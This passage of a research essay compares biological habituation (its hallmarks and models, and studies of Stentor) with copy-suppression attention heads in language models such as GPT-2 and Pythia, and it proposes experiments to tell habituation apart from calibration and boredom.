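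The response to the 1,000-hertz tone is an example of specificity, whereas dishabituation requires a renewed response to the 500-hertz tone itself. Some authors blur this distinction. *Novelty Detection on a Mobile Robot Using Habituation*, for example, uses "dishabituation" for any return of the response when the stimulus changes.

A strong stimulus could restore the old response by undoing habituation, or by arousing the animal so that all its responses grow, which researchers call sensitisation. *Exploring the mechanism of dishabituation* compared the brief rise in skin conductance after each stimulus with the overall level. When the stimuli had no significance, the response to the original stimulus returned after the odd one, independently of any sensitisation, which suggests that the odd stimulus disrupted habituation itself. When the stimuli were significant, earlier responses had not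 died away in time for the same test.

### Habituation in a single cell

*Stentor coeruleus* is a single-celled pond organism that anchors itself to a surface, filters food from the water, and contracts into a ball when jolted. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports that a cell stops responding to repeated jolts of constant force but still responds to stronger ones. Contracting interrupts feeding, so it is worthwhile only if the jolt is a real threat. *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out that a cell can't tell from a single jolt whether the threat is real. A long run of harmless jolts is evidence that they are only moving water.

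*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* tested for potentiation by giving cells two series of 60 taps, one to three minutes apart, with a rest of one to five hours between the series. It followed 100 cells for each of 12 combinations of tap interval and rest. The cells stopped contracting sooner in the second series, but one of the paper's reviewers had long suspected that this only reflected incomplete recovery. A cell that is still partly habituated will reach a low response sooner, even if it habituates no faster than before. The paper therefore compares how fast the response declines from the same level in each series, and concludes that the cells need memory on more than one timescale.

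### Other reasons for a weaker response

Sensory adaptation is a loss of sensitivity in the sense organ. Dishabituation is the usual test for ruling it out, because if a loud noise restores the response to a light touch, the touch receptors must still have been working. Leopardo and Benzaken (2026), in *Does Habituation Occur for the Stimulus or the Outcome of the Stimulus-Elicited Mental Operation?*, give the example of a swimmer getting used to cold water. Much of that is probably sensory adaptation, since temperature receptors in the skin respond less when the temperature stays the same.

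In *Stentor*, sensory adaptation is hard to separate from habituation. Rajan, Albright and colleagues found evidence that the cell needs to make new protein to forget (*Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, 2026). Their results also fit a model in which the cell habituates by inactivating receptors on its surface. In an animal, this would look like sensory adaptation, but a single cell has no nervous system where habituation could happen instead.

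In systems biology, "adaptation" can also mean that an output returns to a fixed level while the input stays on. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) argue in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* that neither this kind of adaptation nor habituation implies the other. For example, a system might stop responding to a steady light within a second but still respond fully to each flash when flashes come a minute apart.

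Stimulus specificity can rule out motor fatigue, because exhausted muscles couldn't produce the same movement at full strength in response to a new stimulus. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* instead distinguishes habituation from fatigue by its reversibility, which is a weak criterion because tired muscles also recover with rest. The fourth hallmark, faster recovery after more frequent stimulation, is more useful because a tired muscle would probably recover more slowly after more frequent use.

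Satiation can look like habituation when an animal works for food. A rat that presses a lever less often may be full, or the food may have become less rewarding through repetition. Lloyd and colleagues recommend testing this by changing the food or introducing an unrelated new stimulus. If the rat starts pressing again, fullness alone can't explain why it slowed down. They also found that animals gradually stop working to switch on a light, which can't make them full.

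Repetition suppression is a drop in neural activity when a stimulus is repeated. It may contribute to habituation, but behaviour need not weaken with it. For example, a person may recognise a picture faster the second time even though parts of the visual system respond less.

Semantic satiation is the temporary loss of a word's meaning after a person says or reads the word many times in a row. Researchers can identify it by comparing judgements about a word's meaning with judgements about its sound or spelling. If repetition slows only the judgements about meaning, the person is still responding normally to the word's sound or spelling.

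Boredom is a feeling, and functional accounts treat it as a signal to change activity when the current one no longer seems worthwhile. The test that distinguishes it from habituation is whether the person or animal looks for something else to do. Habituation doesn't require such a signal, since the response to one stimulus can weaken while everything else continues. A reader can stop hearing the refrigerator and keep reading, and *Stentor* goes back to feeding in the same place. People can also be bored in an empty waiting room, where there is no repeated stimulus to habituate to.

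### A slow memory that weakens the response

Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2024), in *Minimal motifs for habituating systems*, looked for the simplest system that can habituate. Theirs has one memory variable x, which the stimulus u builds up and which decays over time:

dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + x^N)

Here y is the response, β sets how fast the memory builds up, α sets how fast it decays, and N sets how sharply the memory weakens the response. When x is zero, the stimulus passes through unchanged. As x grows, the same stimulus produces a smaller response.

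Suppose each short pulse adds 1 to x, x halves between pulses, and N is 2. Just before the first four pulses, x is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If the first response counts as 1, the next three are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.57, and the response levels off at 0.5. If three pulses are then left out, x falls to 0.125, and the next response returns to 98 percent of the first. If the pulses come twice as often, x has less time to decay, and the response levels off at 15 percent of the first. One variable therefore produces decline, recovery and the first half of the frequency effect.

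The division by 1 + x^N makes the model nonlinear, and habituation requires some nonlinearity. In a linear system, the response to two pulses is the sum of the responses to each pulse alone. If responses can't be negative, whatever remains of the first response can only add to the second, so the second peak can't be smaller than the first.

Other hallmarks need more parts:

- Faster recovery after frequent stimulation appears when two such units are connected in series and the second has the slower memory. Frequent pulses quickly fill the first memory, which then keeps most of the signal from reaching the second. Less frequent pulses get through and leave a trace that takes longer to decay.
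- For weak stimuli to cause more habituation than strong ones, the input to the memory has to pass through a gate that makes strong signals weak and weak signals strong.
- Hidden accumulation appears clearly if the response is u − x, or zero when x is larger than u. The response stays at zero while x continues to grow, so recovery takes longer.
- Dishabituation requires a second stimulus v, which is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. It adds the term −κvx to the equation for x, so that v rapidly erases the memory.

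These additions show that simple systems can produce the hallmarks, but they don't always explain them. The term −κvx, for instance, assumes that a different stimulus erases the memory. The basic model also can't distinguish a 500-hertz tone from a 1,000-hertz tone, because both would add to the same x. To show stimulus specificity, it would need at least partly separate memories for different stimuli.

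Smart and colleagues also report potentiation with a single memory, which occurs because x has not fully decayed when a new series begins. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* describes potentiation in which the response declines faster from the same level. In a model with one memory, equal responses to the same stimulus normally mean equal x, and from the same x the response always declines at the same speed. The faster decline therefore requires another memory that changes how the first one works.

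*Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli* uses a related model, in which a slow storage process feeds back to reduce the response. In this model, the information that the system carries about its input rises steeply at an intermediate level of habituation. The model also reproduced the main features of neural responses in a zebrafish larva that repeatedly saw a looming object. A weaker response therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system carries less information about its input.

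### Subtracting a prediction

According to another kind of theory, animals learn to predict a repeated stimulus and respond only to what differs from the prediction. In Sokolov's version, the brain builds a model of the stimulus and compares each new input with it. In Ramaswami's negative-image model, inhibition develops to match the pattern of excitation the stimulus causes, and so cancels that excitation.

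A simple version can be written with m(n) as the prediction for the nth presentation, u(n) as the stimulus and η as a learning rate between 0 and 1:

error(n) = u(n) − m(n)

m(n+1) = m(n) + η·error(n)

The strength of the response depends on the size of the error. If the stimulus is always 1, the prediction starts at 0, and η is 0.3, the first four errors are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34. This is the negative exponential decline in the original list of hallmarks. Explaining recovery requires also assuming that the prediction fades when the stimulus is absent.

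The two theories predict different responses when a familiar tone suddenly becomes softer. In the basic slow-memory model, a weaker input produces an even weaker response. If the animal instead subtracts a prediction, the softer tone no longer matches that prediction, so the response should grow. Leaving out a tone when the animal expects it should also produce a response.

*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can depend on where it took place, which also fits the prediction theory. An animal that has learned to expect a sound in one cage has less reason to expect it in another, whereas a memory that only adds up recent stimuli should reduce the response equally in both. Hidden accumulation is harder to explain with the prediction theory. Once the prediction is accurate, the error is close to zero and further repetitions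 teach the animal almost nothing, so they shouldn't delay recovery unless they also make the prediction last longer.

### Whether internal responses can habituate

The responses described so far are movements or physiological reactions to external stimuli. Leopardo and Benzaken describe a 2023 study by Elsabbagh and colleagues in which the response was a thought. Participants saw the same simple sum, such as 2 + 3, ten times and were told not to add the numbers. Many added them involuntarily at first, but became less likely to do so with repetition.

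This is some evidence that a mental operation can weaken as a reflex does. But the participants may have become better at following the instruction. Showing a new sum after the tenth presentation would help separate these explanations, since people who had learned to stop adding in general should not add the new numbers either. If they started adding again, the decline would at least be specific to the repeated sum.

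It is also unclear whether the participants habituated to the problem, 2 + 3, or to the answer, 5, a question Leopardo and Benzaken raise. One could test this by following 2 + 3 with either 1 + 4, which has the same answer, or 1 + 5, which has a different one. Weak adding for 1 + 4 but not for 1 + 5 would suggest that the participants had habituated to the answer. That would be the more surprising result, because they would have habituated to something they had produced in their own minds. If only the written problem matters, the study shows an internal response to an external stimulus, which the ordinary definition already covers.

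### A strict and a loose sense

In the strict sense, a response habituates only if experiments show that it has the hallmarks of habituation. Researchers disagree about how many of the ten it needs. In their 2026 review, Smart and colleagues require only decline and spontaneous recovery, and they count a simple electrical circuit among the systems that habituate. Those two hallmarks may be enough for a mathematical theory, but a tired muscle also has them. To show habituation in an animal, researchers also need evidence against fatigue and sensory adaptation, usually from tests of specificity and dishabituation.

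*Habituation: It's not what you think it is* (2023) argues that changes in response during the repetitions are not enough to compare training procedures. If one group of animals hears a tone every second and another every minute, their responses during training differ partly because the tones come at different intervals. Giving both groups the same test afterwards makes the comparison fair.

In the loose sense, habituation is any filter that gives less weight to what is familiar. *Habituation learning*, a review of research on zebrafish larvae, comes closer to this sense. It defines habituation as an ability to filter out irrelevant stimuli, but still requires a progressive decline. Without that requirement, the word also covers a search engine that gives common words less weight than rare ones. The weight of "the" need not fall with each search for it or recover when the searches stop, so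 a filter can be habituation in the loose sense without having any of the ten hallmarks.

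## Whether suppression in language models is habituation

The argument for calling suppression habituation has two premises:

1. Habituation is a stimulus-specific decline in a response, caused by earlier exposure to the stimulus.
2. Suppression heads lower the logits of particular tokens because those tokens occurred earlier in the text.

If both are true, it seems to follow that models with suppression heads habituate.

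*Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) defines habituation as a progressive decrease in the response to repeated stimulation. The first premise is too broad because it omits "progressive" and "repeated". Fatigue, which doesn't count as habituation, is easy to rule out in a transformer, because the model applies the same weights at every token. But other declines also fail to meet the definition. A shopper who has put milk in her basket won't pick up a second carton, though she will still pick up bread. Her tendency to take milk has declined because of an earlier event, and the decline is specific to milk, but it isn't habituation, because it happened all at once after she took a single carton.

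The second premise is half true. L10H7 can act only on words in the context, so an earlier occurrence is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because the head doesn't suppress "fair" in "All's fair in love and". In the name task, it lowers the logit of "Mary", which occurs once, more than that of "John", which occurs twice. More accurately, these heads lower the logits of tokens that occurred earlier and that other parts of the model are now promoting. Whether that is still habituation depends on what we count as the stimulus and the response.

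### Stimulus and response

The most natural mapping treats a word in the text as the stimulus and the rise in that word's logit as the response. This response occurs in contextual entrainment, where even a random word such as "Promotion" becomes more probable once it has appeared. Habituation would then mean that the response shrinks as the word is repeated.

The parts of the model that promote a word mostly respond more strongly with repetition, which is the opposite of habituation. In loops, each copy of a sentence makes the next one more probable, and the repetition neurons that Hiraoka and Inui found become more active as the loop continues. Even in the listing task, where models avoid repeats, Yan and Jia found that the MLPs' logits for all three answers increased from one answer to the next. The MLPs therefore promote "Beijing" more strongly after the model has written it, and late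 layers have to counteract a growing signal.

This doesn't rule out habituation, because a response can weaken when inhibition builds up against unchanged or growing excitation, which is how Ramaswami's negative-image theory describes habituation in animals. The relevant measure is the net effect on the word's logit.

Attention head L10H7 does not itself habituate, because its output grows when copying grows. Likewise, an inhibitory neuron that quiets a reflex does not habituate. At most, the model habituates by means of the head.

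In the listing task, one could also treat the request for a Chinese city as the stimulus and "Beijing" as the response. The model in effect gets this request three times, and "Beijing" becomes less likely after the first. But the model still answers every time, so its response to the request hasn't weakened, and it has only stopped choosing one of the possible answers.

### Whether one occurrence is enough

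A single exposure can start habituation. In the simplest models of habituation with a slow memory, the second response is already smaller than the first. But we can only see this if the stimulus is presented twice, and "love" occurs only once in "All's fair in love and". The head lowers the prediction of another "love", and the next word is "war".

We could count the copying signal at "and" as a second, internal presentation, but L10H7 reduces this signal the first time it appears. A decline would require the same signal to produce a high logit at first and a lower one later. The listing task has the same problem, since attention already lowers the first answer's logit when the second answer is due.

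*Copying Before Suppression* includes an experiment that changes the number of times a name occurs. In the fully trained Pythia 2.8B, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the second "John" in the prompt with a third name. The lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by 4.08 logits, so the second occurrence had greatly reduced the model's preference for "John" relative to "Mary". This result fits the second premise better than anything known about L10H7.

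Still, a comparison of one occurrence with two can't show a progressive decline. The second "John" identifies who is giving the drink, and people rarely give drinks to themselves. The model may avoid predicting "John" for that reason rather than because the name was repeated. The experiment also measured the whole model, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from a suppressing head.

### A trigger that needs a prediction

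L10H7's suppression depends on what the model is about to predict, but this doesn't by itself rule out habituation. A habituated reflex seems to depend only on past stimuli, yet some theories of habituation involve prediction. Sokolov's is one, and *Habituation as optimal filtering* describes a later version by Wagner, in which the animal compares the stimulus with memories that past stimuli activate.

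But in Sokolov's theory, the animal's expectation of a tone weakens its response to the tone, whereas in copy suppression the head weakens the model's prediction.

The closest match to Sokolov's theory in a language model is the induction head. When a passage is repeated, GPT-2 predicts the second occurrence almost perfectly, so its loss falls sharply. If habituation is a fall in prediction error, copying by induction heads produces it, while suppression increases the error whenever the copied word is correct. The comparison is loose, because researchers calculate the loss from outside and a model in use doesn't act on it. But anyone who argues from prediction that suppression is habituation has to explain why suppression, rather than copying, is the right analogue.

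### A memory held only in the context

A model's weights don't change while it reads. *Copying Before Suppression* showed, by moving a mature head into an early checkpoint, that in Pythia the ability to suppress a repeated name such as "John" comes from training. The prompt only supplies the name, so one might object that the model has learned nothing from its exposure to "John".

This objection is too strict, because the definition of habituation doesn't restrict where the memory is stored. *Stentor* may store it in its surface receptors, and some researchers hold that an electrical circuit can habituate. A transformer stores keys and values for every token it has read, and later positions use them, so exposure does change its state.

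This memory doesn't fade with time as an animal's does. An animal's response would recover over a week without the stimulus, but if someone leaves a conversation with a chatbot for a week and then continues it with the same text in the context, every earlier "Beijing" is as available as before.

Only more text can weaken the memory. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same continuation and measured how quickly the difference between their internal states shrank. After t tokens of continuation, the difference was roughly proportional to

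t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers.

With α = 0.6, ten times as much text reduces the difference to a quarter. Xiang attributes the decay to dilution, in which each new token takes a share of the attention and leaves less for the prompt.

Dilution could produce something like spontaneous recovery. As "Beijing" gets further back in the context, the suppressing heads should attend to it less and suppress it less. In ordinary text the copying heads would also attend to it less, so "Beijing" could become either more or less likely overall. In a list, the model recalls "Beijing" from its weights, and that recall may fade less. If so, a model that writes a long paragraph about each city should start to repeat its earliest answers after fewer cities than a model that writes only the names.

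### The hallmarks

The table applies the ten hallmarks to both mechanisms. "Untested" means that the experiments described so far don't settle the matter.

| Hallmark | Copy suppression | Promote-then-suppress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decline | Untested | Untested; each earlier answer occurs once |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | Untested | Untested |
| 3. Potentiation | Untested | Untested |
| 4. Frequency | Untested | Untested |
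| 5. Intensity | Not met; a stronger copied prediction attracts more suppression | Untested |
| 6. Hidden accumulation | Untested | Untested |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | Met; the head lowers the copied word and related forms | Met; late layers lower earlier answers and raise new ones |
| 8. Dishabituation | Untested | Untested |
| 9. Weakening dishabituation | Untested | Untested |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Not met; nothing remains outside the context | Not met; nothing remains outside the context |

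Specificity is the only hallmark of habituation that either mechanism clearly meets, and the shopper's behaviour meets it too. Under the criteria in Smart and colleagues' 2026 review, habituation requires only decline and spontaneous recovery, and neither has been tested.

The entry for intensity depends on treating the strength of the copied prediction as the intensity of the stimulus. Animals usually habituate less to strong stimuli, but when McDougall and colleagues strengthened the copied prediction of "Mary", the negative heads attended to that name more. If intensity meant something else, such as whether the word is in capitals, this hallmark would be untested too.

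### Tests that vary the number of repetitions

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Each prompt starts with N copies of a noun, where N is 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30. The adjacent probe measures the probability that the noun comes next right after the last copy, and the displaced probe measures it in a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

Wang used the adjacent probe on three models, and the probability climbed and levelled off by about 20 copies, as one would expect from copying. With the displaced probe, the average probability peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. In Qwen2.5-14B, it rose to 22.3 percent at three copies and then fell to 6.5 percent at 30.

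Wang's main measure is the drop for each word:

drop = (highest probability − probability at N = 30) / highest probability.

The average drop ranged from 0.138 in SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.733 in Qwen2.5-14B, and Wang stresses that it was reliably above zero in every model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search for the highest probability includes N = 30. The drop therefore can't be negative, and random variation alone would make its average positive.

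The average curves are more informative, and they vary more. Wang tried five openings for the new sentence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average probability peaked early with only one opening and was highest at 30 copies with the other four. The decline is large in some models and hard to see in others, and it doesn't simply grow with model size.

To find the cause, Wang tested four models with the 30 copies of the noun replaced by other material, such as 30 random nouns or 30 copies of "table". The probability of the original noun was then below 0.001. With 30 words of related meaning, it was between 0.012 and 0.031, compared with 0.042 to 0.260 for the full repetition. Wang concludes that the effect depends on exact repetition of the word. But none of these replacements contain the noun, so the test shows why its probability is high in the first place and not why it falls after the peak.

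A smaller experiment tests the fall in probability better. Each prompt contained a noun as the answer to a question, then a block of repeated or random words, then a second request for the answer. When the block consisted of copies of the answer, the answer's probability rose and then fell in three of the four models, with average drops between 0.058 and 0.136. Blocks of "table" or random nouns did not produce this pattern, even though the answer was in the prompt. The decline therefore seems to be specific to the repeated word, though it was much smaller in this experiment.

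This is some evidence of a stimulus-specific decline with repetition, which is more than anyone has shown for a suppression head. The initial rise doesn't rule out habituation, since animals can also respond more at first to a strong stimulus. But even after 30 copies, the noun is far more probable than it would be without any (10.9 percent versus less than 0.1 percent in Qwen2.5-7B). The decline reverses only part of the large increase that repetition caused.

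Wang didn't vary the spacing of the copies, test for recovery or introduce an unrelated strong stimulus. Research on semantic satiation inspired the schedule of repetitions, but Wang explicitly avoids claiming a mechanism like human fatigue.

The experiment also doesn't show whether suppression heads cause the decline. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention that went to the whole block of copies rose from 11 percent at three copies to 47 percent at 30, while the attention per copy fell. Wang averaged over all heads, so these figures don't distinguish attention from suppression heads, which would make the noun less likely, from attention from copying heads, which would make it more likely. The attention sinks that Yona and colleagues studied are a less likely cause, because they appeared only after at least 450 copies in the models tested.

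One could settle this by repeating the displaced probe in GPT-2 Small with L10H7 and L11H10 mean-ablated together, since L11H10 partly makes up for the loss of L10H7. If the decline appears in the intact model but not in the ablated one, these heads cause it.

Other evidence is thin. A forum post reports that over 20 repetitions of a sentence, the size of the MLP output at "dog" in Qwen3-4B fell by about 43 percent in layer 2 and rose by about 45 percent in layer 35. The forum automatically rejected the post as machine-written. Even if the numbers are right, they don't measure how strongly the model predicts "dog".

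Levelling off is also weak evidence of habituation. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) analyses mathematically how a transformer's processing of a fixed ending converges as the block before it repeats more times. A response can converge after rising or falling, so levelling off supports habituation only if it follows a decline.

### The argument that suppression is only calibration

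The opposing argument is that suppression heads correct probabilities, since suppression reduces the average loss only where a token's probability was too high. On this view, habituation is not needed to explain suppression.

The starting point is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. What a mechanism achieves doesn't settle how it works, and animal habituation also has an explanation in terms of correct probabilities. In *Habituation as optimal filtering*, an animal estimates how strong a stimulus really is and responds according to the probability that the strength exceeds a danger threshold:

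y = Φ((x − ψ) / σ)

Here y is the response, x the estimated strength, ψ the threshold and σ the animal's uncertainty. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the distance from the threshold into a probability.

Suppose the estimate is one unit below the threshold. With σ = 1, the probability of danger is 16 percent. If repeated harmless stimuli halve σ, the probability falls to 2 percent, even though the estimate hasn't changed. The animal responds less because it is more certain that the stimulus is harmless. This model leaves out long-term habituation but reproduces all the other hallmarks.

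If correcting probabilities ruled out habituation, this animal wouldn't habituate either. One mechanism could fit both descriptions, because "calibration" can describe what it achieves and "habituation" can describe how its response changes with exposure. The claim that suppression is only calibration therefore needs a separate argument.

But a mechanism can calibrate a model's confidence without being a form of habituation. Entropy neurons, for example, adjust confidence but don't target familiar words. L10H7 is closer to a filter for familiar words, since it acts on particular words already in the text. The filter is partial, because L10H7 suppresses those words only when earlier layers predict them.

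Text also differs from the stimuli that animals usually habituate to. For *Stentor*, a run of harmless jolts is evidence that the next one will be harmless too, so a predictor should learn to respond less to them. In Wikipedia articles, the more often a word has occurred, the more likely it is to occur next, so a predictor should learn to expect repeated words more. Suppression is therefore useful in text where copying has raised a word's probability too far, but a general decline in the predicted probability of repeated words would usually make predictions worse.

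The result of one of Wang's controls is hard to reconcile with a pure calibration account of the displaced decline. In some prompts, the repeated word was the correct completion of the new sentence, as in "The word repeated above is". More copies should make the answer more obvious, yet its average probability peaked at five or ten copies and then fell in all four models. This drop looks more like an error than a correction. But text with 30 copies of a noun in a row is rare, and training that makes a model accurate on ordinary text doesn't guarantee accuracy on such text.

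The useful version of "only calibration" is the mechanistic claim that the number and timing of a word's earlier occurrences make no further difference to suppression once we account for how strongly the model predicts the word and how often such predictions are right.

### An experiment that would separate the two views

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of the research on copy suppression, notes that the evidence doesn't fully rule out a broader function such as "novelty detection" or "prediction correction", which roughly correspond to the two views here. It also lists the effect of a stronger copying signal as untested. McDougall and colleagues did measure how the heads' attention changes when only that signal varies and the text stays fixed. What's still missing is an experiment that varies the exposure while holding the signal fixed.

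GPT-2 Small is a good first model to test because researchers already know which of its heads suppress copying. The prompts would all be about 500 tokens long and end in the same words, such as "A university in". "Beijing" would occur 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, either close together or spread out, with the last occurrence always at the same distance from the end. Neutral words would fill the remaining positions, because if extra copies made the prompt longer, any change in suppression could be an effect of position.

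At the last position, the researchers would fix the prediction that L10H7 receives, in two versions:

- In one version, they set the part of the head's query input that lies along the unembedding vector for "Beijing" to the same value in every prompt. Everything else in the query can still vary.
- In the other, they take the whole query from one reference prompt and use it in all the others. This also fixes the signs of copying that the logit lens doesn't show.

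In both versions, the keys and values come from the actual prompt. The outcome is the head's direct effect on the logit of "Beijing". If exposure matters in the first version but not in the second, the query carries information from earlier layers about the number or timing of occurrences.

Suppression may grow with the number of occurrences simply because of the softmax in attention. If every copy of "Beijing" has an attention score s higher than each of the m other tokens, then n copies together receive the share

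n·e^s / (n·e^s + m).

With s = 4 and m = 500, this share is 10 percent for one copy, 18 for two, 30 for four, 47 for eight and 64 for sixteen. If a head's query stayed fixed, its suppression of "Beijing" would therefore increase with each repetition and slowly level off. If another 500 tokens of neutral text followed four copies, their share would fall from 30 to 18 percent, which would look like partial recovery.

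These two effects could satisfy a minimal definition of habituation, even though the head only adds up matching tokens. Spacing is a better test, because in animals more frequent stimuli cause a deeper decline in response. In the formula, only the numbers of tokens matter, so 16 copies close together should have the same effect as 16 spread out, apart from any effect of position on attention.

To test the calibration view, we also need to know how often copied predictions are right. Researchers could search OpenWebText for places where the layers before L10H7 give a repeated word a probability of about 50 percent, group them by the number of earlier occurrences, and count how often the word comes next. If it comes next 20 percent of the time, the best reduction in the logit is 1.39. If more occurrences raise the frequency to 30 percent, the best reduction is 0.85. A head that only calibrates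 should then suppress the word less after more repetitions.

| Change, with the prediction held fixed | If the model habituates | If suppression is only calibration |
|---|---|---|
| More earlier occurrences | Suppression grows and levels off | Suppression falls if copied predictions are right more often after more occurrences, and grows if they are right less often |
| The same number, closer together | Suppression is stronger | No change, unless spacing affects how often copied predictions are right |
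| A stretch of other text after the last occurrence | Suppression fades | No change, unless the stretch affects how often copied predictions are right |
| A striking, unrelated sentence near the end | Suppression of "Beijing" drops for a while | No more change than after a dull sentence of the same length |

If copied predictions are right less often after more occurrences, the first row can't distinguish between the views, and the other rows matter more. The striking sentence is the most demanding test, because dilution works much the same way for a striking sentence and a dull one of equal length.

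The result could also be mixed, with L10H7 responding mainly to the prediction and slightly to the number of copies. It would then be useful to measure how much each contributes. The name-task experiments suggest that the prediction plays a large role.

Researchers should then apply the same design to the listing task in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model recalls "Beijing" in that task even when the word hasn't appeared, which gives a natural baseline with no exposure. They would first have to find the model's suppressing heads.

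### What either result would imply about boredom

If suppression grew with closely spaced repetitions, faded afterwards and dropped after a striking sentence, that would be good evidence of habituation to individual words. It would not be good evidence of boredom, which involves a signal to change the activity itself, because a model that stops writing "Beijing" still goes on listing cities.

If suppression depended only on the prediction and its accuracy, a model's avoidance of repeats would be even weaker evidence of boredom. We could then explain why the model doesn't repeat "Beijing" without assuming that repetition has any lasting effect on it. This wouldn't rule out boredom, which could depend on other parts of the network.

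*Interrupting the Loop* (2026) gives some reason to distinguish reduced repetition from a change of activity. It compares base models writing freely under a condition called habituation, which damps repetition, with models that the experimenters periodically interrupted with a new subject. Judges rated the interrupted text as more coherent than the habituated text and more surprising, by 1.19 to 1.35 points depending on the interval. But the experimenters imposed the changes of subject, so the result doesn't show that the models had any tendency to seek them.

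A test for boredom would have to let the model choose to switch tasks. Researchers could offer the switch at regular points during a long, repetitive task and measure whether the model takes it more readily as the task goes on. Repeating the test with the suppression heads removed would show whether they affect the switching.
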